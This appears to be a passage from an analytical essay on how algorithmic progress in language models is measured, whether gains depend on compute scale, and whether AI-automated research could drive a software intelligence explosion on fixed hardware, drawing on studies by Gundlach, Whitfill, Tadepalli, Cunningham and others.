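The tests used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a twenty-thousandth of Chinchilla's size. In each test, the researchers swapped one component for an alternative and compared how much compute each version needed to reduce its loss, or prediction error, to 5.3. That is a low standard of performance, but every version could reach it.

| Change | Gain |
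|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step of a layer rather than after it | 1.87-fold |
| A newer optimiser | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way to represent the order of the tokens | 1.44-fold |
| A newer function for each unit to apply to its input | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the weight adjustments | Under 1.05-fold |

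None of these changes saved as much as half the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report larger savings than later comparisons do.

The savings from different components also overlap. The researchers built a model with four older components at once, making it close to the first Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate results suggests that this model should need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare testing components separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate how much of the car's progress came from the engine.

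They then compared the modern Transformer with an even older network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory of what it has read. A Transformer instead lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the passage. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

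Gundlach and colleagues took three more gains from other papers: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better training text, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, and the regression's total is 290 times larger.

### The gain grows with the training run

The researchers found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower loss, which takes more compute. The compute-equivalent gain from switching to the Transformer therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured.

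A scaling law shows why. Suppose the reducible error is a × C<sup>−p</sup> with the old method and b × C<sup>−q</sup> with the new one, where C is the training compute. If the gain is f, the new method reaches the old method's error with only C ÷ f. So

a × C<sup>−p</sup> = b × (C ÷ f)<sup>−q</sup>,

which gives

f = (a ÷ b)<sup>1/q</sup> × C<sup>1−p/q</sup>.

If p and q are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the new method's error falls faster and its gain keeps growing. If q is smaller, the gain shrinks, and with enough compute the new method becomes worse than the old one.

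Gundlach and colleagues measured p at 0.067 for the LSTM and q at 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the gain grows as C<sup>0.28</sup>. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9, and a hundredfold increase by about 3.6, roughly the increase from 7.9 to 29. If a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much to match its performance.

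The same formulas imply that the two methods perform equally well at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, and that an LSTM would be better below that. That amount of compute is outside the range of the experiments, but the result is consistent with a remark in the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when researchers scale them down.

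By contrast, the advantage from the four smaller changes grew only slowly with compute, because the model with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093.

### A correction that matters more in larger runs

The other scale-dependent improvement is a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, so each would increase roughly 3.2-fold with ten times the compute.

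Following Kaplan's rule does more damage in larger runs, because the rule gives models too little text and the shortage grows with scale. With 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the 2023 level, the rule gives a model about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text. That is less than one token per parameter, while the best ratio is about 20.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting this mistake using published scaling laws, without training any models. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.7-fold at the 2023 level and about 46-fold at 10<sup>25</sup>. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain is smaller but still grows quickly, from about 2.4-fold at the 2023 level to 17-fold at 10<sup>25</sup>.

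### Rebuilding the total

To explain the historical gain, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the 2023 level of compute. They estimate that three factors multiply to about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

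Because the factors multiply, a fair comparison of their shares counts the doublings in each. By this measure, the two scale-dependent improvements make up 88% of the total. The regression's estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in their exponents might explain the gap.

The rebuilt total works out to about 2.1-fold a year. Earlier versions of the paper gave higher totals, including 6,930-fold for the same years, and other writers still quote them. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research group Forethought, uses 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025.

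Algorithmic progress was much slower for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from algorithms at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP was only about 20-fold. They note that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would give a gain of about 32-fold in ten years, so hardware may have improved more than software at that scale.

These figures make it hard to say how much of the progress since 2012 came from software. Without the Transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to get the same results. But if they had discovered the Transformer and never built larger computers, it would have reduced the compute they needed by less than a factor of ten. As with the invented chess ratings, part of the gain comes from combining better software with more compute.

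### Growth that depends on the comparison

Scale-dependent improvements can also make progress seem to continue when nobody is improving the method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, each time with more compute. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it is always twice as efficient. If the gain over the LSTM starts at 100-fold, a figure invented for illustration, the measurements would be:

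| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 433-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 706-fold | 2-fold |

Both columns describe the same models. A researcher who used the LSTM as the reference would report rapid exponential progress in algorithms, though the developer had only bought more compute, while one who used the ordinary Transformer would report no progress. Fast progress measured against an old method therefore doesn't mean that next year's methods will be better than this year's.

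The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption of a constant twofold gain may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The studies disagree about its size, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10<sup>20</sup>. If either is right, Gundlach and colleagues understated how much of the historical gain depends on scale.

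Some gains may instead shrink with scale. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Forethought expects gains in the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to grow with scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but nobody has yet measured this clearly.

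### How far the small experiments reach

The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 level of compute is roughly 100,000 times more than these runs used. When results are extrapolated that far, a small error in an exponent can cause a large error in the estimated total gain. The exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer differ by 0.026. When the researchers made this difference 25% larger or smaller and kept the measured result at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

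The exponents may also depend on the data. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants imply an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, far above 0.093. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.093, compared with 91 times under Hoffmann's constants. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's team used different text and split it into tokens differently. A third team, which split text the same way as Gundlach's team, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106.

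The comparison also depends on one LSTM design. The researchers tuned its learning rate, and a two-layer version did worse than the single-layer one at every size. But people spent many years learning how best to scale Transformers, and few have studied how to scale LSTMs. With as much study, an LSTM might have improved faster with compute, which would make the Transformer's lead smaller.

The Transformer has a further advantage that operation counts leave out. An LSTM has to process a passage's tokens in order, while a Transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits graphics chips much better. In Hooker's terms, the Transformer also won the hardware lottery, so its advantage over the LSTM may be larger in training time than in FLOP.

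Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training text. Their factor of 3 comes from a study in which most older web collections were within threefold of each other in efficiency, but that study claims a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Better data might also change the exponent, and then the gain from data would depend on scale too.

Earlier research is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. But a 2022 translation study found that several designs, including an LSTM-Transformer hybrid, improved similarly with more data, and many theorists think the exponent depends mainly on the data. There is therefore reasonable support for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but the estimate of its size at the 2023 level of compute could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

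### What regressions assume

Statistical studies avoid the long extrapolation because they use real models, including some very large ones. But they usually assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the 22,000-fold figure, builds progress into the scaling law as a constant exponential trend. Such a fit in effect averages over many levels of performance to get one rate, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains of a similar study.

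If gains do grow with compute, this assumption hides it. Training runs have become larger every year, so an improvement that appeared only because the runs were larger can look like an effect of time in a regression. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also found that the estimated pace of progress could vary about tenfold, depending on whether researchers picked an easy or a hard performance target. Gains that depend on scale would produce this pattern, but so would old methods that stop improving altogether.

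Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their work on combined tests. Their formula is

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms. They assume that progress raises b and leaves k alone. To test this, they would need leading models trained with very different amounts of compute, and they did not have enough of them.

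Ho and colleagues estimated k, which measures how much models gain from extra compute, from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained by the same recipe. Their estimates were 0.18 for the first family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which imply that algorithms improve 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, respectively. Taken at face value, the newest recipe gained the least from extra compute, whereas Transformers had gained more from it than the LSTMs they replaced. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Four models per family are too few to show whether k has changed.

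Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines the 2024 regression's assumption that all developers are equally good at any given time. In practice, a developer's methods affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

The regression underestimates algorithmic progress if the developers with the most data also have the best algorithms. But it overestimates progress if developers with better algorithms use less data, which they might do if they are already ahead and see no need for more. Data then seems less useful than it is, because modest amounts of it go with good results. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these figures depend heavily on his assumptions.

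To judge which error is more likely, Whitfill compares the regression with experiments. When researchers keep the algorithm fixed and vary only the data, the exponent for data is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the regression. Whitfill's correction is ninefold because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent. He calls the correction a first guess, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

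The ninefold correction applies to the growth rate rather than the total, so applying it to the whole estimate would shrink a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years to about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a larger gain than that, even in tiny models and without better data. The full ninefold correction is therefore probably too large, but the objection itself is sound.

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the algorithm and the amount of compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues did this, so their tests avoid his objection, but the tests are very small. Repeating them with much larger LSTMs would be the most direct check, though it would be expensive and would produce models of little use.

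### Developers with fewer chips

Competition between developers is a rough natural test of whether algorithms can replace hardware. If they can, developers with fewer chips should be able to stay close to the leaders. The best-known case is the Chinese company DeepSeek. American export rules limited the chips it could buy. According to its technical report, it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market with slower connections between them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the calculation with short 8-bit numbers.

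Training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 used a few months later, but about 250 times the level at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Transformers beat LSTMs several hundredfold. DeepSeek had less hardware than its richest rivals but still enough to benefit from scale-dependent methods. Its success shows that good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of compute, but it is little evidence of what anyone could do with a thousandth as much.

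Other developers with small budgets have kept up too. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report that smaller, cheaper open models have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. They argue that whether the gap will close depends on how people measure it.

Suppose two developers start out equal. Better algorithms and cheaper chips triple the effective compute of both every year, and the leader also increases its physical compute fivefold each year. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the gap between their models' reducible errors grows to about 32% of the starting error in the third year, then shrinks to 13% by the tenth and 2% by the twentieth. But the ratio between the errors keeps growing, and by the tenth year the smaller developer's model has more than 17 times as much reducible error as the leader's.

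Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between models with less and more compute eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. It may never close on measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. In their example, one software engineer checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so she will eventually hardly notice the difference between the models. Another wants to hand over the longest task possible and will always prefer the model with more compute. A small gap on a popular test is therefore weak evidence that better software has removed the need for more computing power.

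Their calculation also assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally. If gains grow with scale, the larger developer benefits more from each new method, and the smaller one takes longer to catch up.

Distillation makes the natural test harder to interpret, because a follower's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the leader's model it learned from. In early 2025, OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Ho and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, and that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They excluded the models they knew to be distilled, but including them only lowered the estimated rate of progress from about sixfold to fivefold a year. This is some reassurance about the average rate, but it doesn't show how much any particular follower's performance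 depends on a stronger model.

Followers can also adopt published methods, such as the Transformer, without first proving in a large training run that they work. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Someone with only small machines might therefore reject it.

Forethought adds that the same improvements become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM on the machines of 2026, because it might still be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one. If so, larger computers help researchers find better algorithms as well as run them, much as Moravec argued in 1976.

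## Whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware

If AI companies could get no new chips, software progress might slow down and stop, since larger computers may help researchers find better algorithms. Or AI systems might take over the research and keep improving their own programs on the same chips. The statistician I. J. Good expected something like the second outcome. He argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

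Holding hardware fixed would be the clearest test of whether software or computing power drives progress, but nobody has run that test. Researchers instead have to infer the result from years in which software and hardware both improved.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet his tools did not make his team radically more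 productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a system's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A computer mouse helps an engineer edit a design, but the engineer's brain stays the same. Still, in the discussion of his post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he accepted that most AIs would not take off. His example was an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It can translate itself, and the new copy may run faster, but it produces the same instructions as the old one, so a second round gains nothing. Hanson replied that it was an open question which kinds of AI would do better.

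### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on what economists call an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and researchers improve it at a rate proportional to A<sup>p</sup>, then the exponent p is the elasticity.

If p is 0.5, each doubling of A takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is 1.5, each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. In that case, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. No real system could do this, so p would have to fall eventually.

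In most industries p is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Automating research could offset this, because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. Suppose doubling the total research done so far makes algorithms 2.3 times as efficient. The chips can then do 2.3 times as much research a month, but the next doubling needs only twice as much research as the last one, so it takes less time. If efficiency had risen only 1.7-fold, the next doubling would take longer. The threshold is a return of 1, meaning that doubling the total research doubles efficiency.

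### Can thinking replace experiments?

This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. In practice they also need compute to test their ideas, and frozen hardware would limit it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the amount of effective research:

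F = (γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

K is experimental compute, L is the thinking done by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>.

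The table applies the formula with equal weights and compute frozen at its present level. The entries are multiples of today's research.

| σ | Ten times the thinking | A thousand times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the rows are fairly close together with ten times as much thinking, but they are far apart with a thousand times as much, which is the range that matters if a company can run millions of AI researchers.

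Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes. The estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages doubled relative to the price of compute would use about six times as much compute per employee.

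They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than just a certain number of operations. Each such experiment costs more as models grow, and its price has risen faster than wages. With these experiments as the input, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

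Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not change σ, but if the ratio shifted over the years, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments almost constant. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

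Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their data. It shows that if σ is below 1, software can take off on fixed hardware only if each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier to find. In that case, progress would also have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers, which they think is fairly implausible.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Epoch AI argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration driven by software, based on a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this value would limit progress to about six times today's speed, however many superhuman researchers contributed. It argues that this limit is implausibly low because abundant researchers could design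 better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every other part of the work.

The factory figures also come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, while an AI takeover of research could change it many thousandfold. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Also, if a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

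Forethought also responds to the claim that researchers need large experiments. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but it relies on the measured rate of progress. If much of the measured gain appeared only because training runs grew, as Gundlach and colleagues found, progress in the methods themselves might have slowed unnoticed.

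Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, identifies a related crux, which is whether the most important improvements show up in small models or only with a large amount of compute. Most of the Transformer's advantage requires a large amount of compute to show up.

Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly matter at first but could stop the acceleration later. It estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies training time as another possible constraint, since each new generation of models could take months to train, but it describes workarounds as plausible.

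### More AI researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli doubts that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, though most models of self-improvement imply this by counting research as a single quantity. He suggests that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of inference compute does on them.

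Total research eventually stops growing unless AI becomes both more efficient and able to do more of the research tasks. Suppose AI becomes extremely efficient but can do only half the tasks. People still have to do the rest, and with Tadepalli's central value for how easily tasks replace one another (a σ of 0.61), total research can never exceed about six times what the people could do alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Now suppose AI can do nearly every task but its efficiency stays the same. If a company employs 100 researchers and its chips can do the work of another 300, total research cannot exceed the work of 400.

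Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and another for capability, and progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The return for efficiency is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

To measure capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of its growth to software. He uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. This gives a return of 3.45.

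He repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The capability estimate of 3.45 is also less secure than it looks, because the median draw was 2.01 and his figure for long tasks comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

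Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows matters more than all the other uncertainties combined. Tadepalli's rate is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The highest, based on falling prices, would give a return of 1.36 if used alone. That estimate may be too high for this purpose, because developers lower prices partly by training small models for longer, which takes extra compute. The lowest includes only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale. If training runs could no longer grow, these might be the only gains to continue, and the return would be about 0.1.

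He acknowledges that his model also leaves out training and experimental compute. He mentions an alternative measure of research inputs that includes experimental compute and grows about 3.2-fold a year. Using that measure instead of staff numbers lowers the return on efficiency to 0.8, and the acceleration fades.

### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. Their main model follows a single loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on Ho and colleagues' way of combining tests. Progress sustains itself if

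return to research × growth in research per point × points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research inputs have grown at about the same rate. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so for progress to sustain itself, each point must raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A threefold improvement in algorithms adds about seven points, which at that rate make research nearly three times as productive, roughly enough to produce the next threefold improvement.

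The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

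Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' work is only part of research. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest points may be worth more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach found for operations in the NanoGPT speedrun, the threshold would be about 36%.

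### Algorithms that need larger computers

These calculations assume that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute, so that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

Here C is capability, and better algorithms increase it only until A reaches T. Suppose T stays at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, whereas the usual formula would give a capability of 10,000. If the developer then doubles its training compute to 20, capability rises to 400, because the larger run can use more of what researchers have already discovered.

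If the world were like this, AI researchers could develop excellent algorithms on fixed hardware but gain nothing from them until someone built more chips. Real algorithmic gains are less extreme, but scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer partly work this way.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for methods that work well in large training runs. If they expected no more compute, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small ones, as university researchers already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

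### Why the two models disagree

Tadepalli's central estimates are just high enough for acceleration, while Cunningham and colleagues' are clearly too low. Both give almost the same return to research, 1.07 and 1, but they disagree because they make different assumptions about how much research AI does.

Tadepalli's condition applies in the long run, as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. Doubling AI's efficiency then doubles the supply of researchers, so a return just above 1 is enough to sustain improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe the present, when people still do much of the work and a better model therefore raises total research by less. Their estimates imply that each round of improvement is a little over half as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself (9% × 6.5 ≈ 0.6).

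The two results are therefore compatible, because feedback could be too weak in 2026 and become strong enough later, when AI can do more of the work. Tadepalli extrapolates from test results, while Cunningham and colleagues rely on what engineers say about their own productivity. Tadepalli also counts the extra copies of an AI that greater efficiency allows, which Cunningham and colleagues include only in an extension of their model.

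### What AI has done for AI research so far

AI already does some of this research. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic reports that the speed-up its models achieved rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic was measuring its own models, but the improvement is too large to dismiss as noise.

However, faster training code only trains the same small model sooner; it doesn't make the model more capable. The size of the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and developers have already tuned the code for their largest runs. Even if a leading developer got the full 52-fold saving and used it all for more training, the corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the reducible error would halve. To halve it again, the AI would have to find another saving of the same size.

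Speeding up one part of a process also helps less and less. Suppose two necessary steps each take 50 hours. If AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, which is less than a twofold gain. AI is likely to speed up work on the code, because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster. Checking whether a new architecture is better may take a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce spurts of progress in the parts that are easy to check that will fade unless it also improves the rest.

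METR's experiments with the NanoGPT speedrun fit this expectation. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People could keep finding more, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, which is harder to automate, by comparing Claude's decisions with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If that result holds outside the company, it is better evidence about self-improvement than faster code is, because choosing good experiments avoids wasting compute on bad ones.

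### How much room is left

Some gains have a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. Landauer's limit on energy matters less here, because better software cannot lower the energy a fixed chip uses per operation. It can only get more out of each operation.

Nobody knows how much further software can improve on fixed hardware, and complexity theory does not provide an answer. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* notes that progress may continue for a while if current systems are far from the theoretical limit of intelligence per unit of compute. However, it also notes that the most important quantity in its model cannot yet be measured and has no historical analogue.

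The human brain gives a rough idea of how much further software could improve. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as a brain performs by age 30. If software became three times as efficient each year, closing that gap would take just under six years. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain puts the gap between 5-fold and 50,000-fold, which would take between one and a half and ten years to close at the same rate.

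Evolution gave the brain a head start, so these figures may overstate how much software can still improve on fixed hardware. They may also understate it, since a program designed for chips might learn the same things with far fewer operations than a brain.
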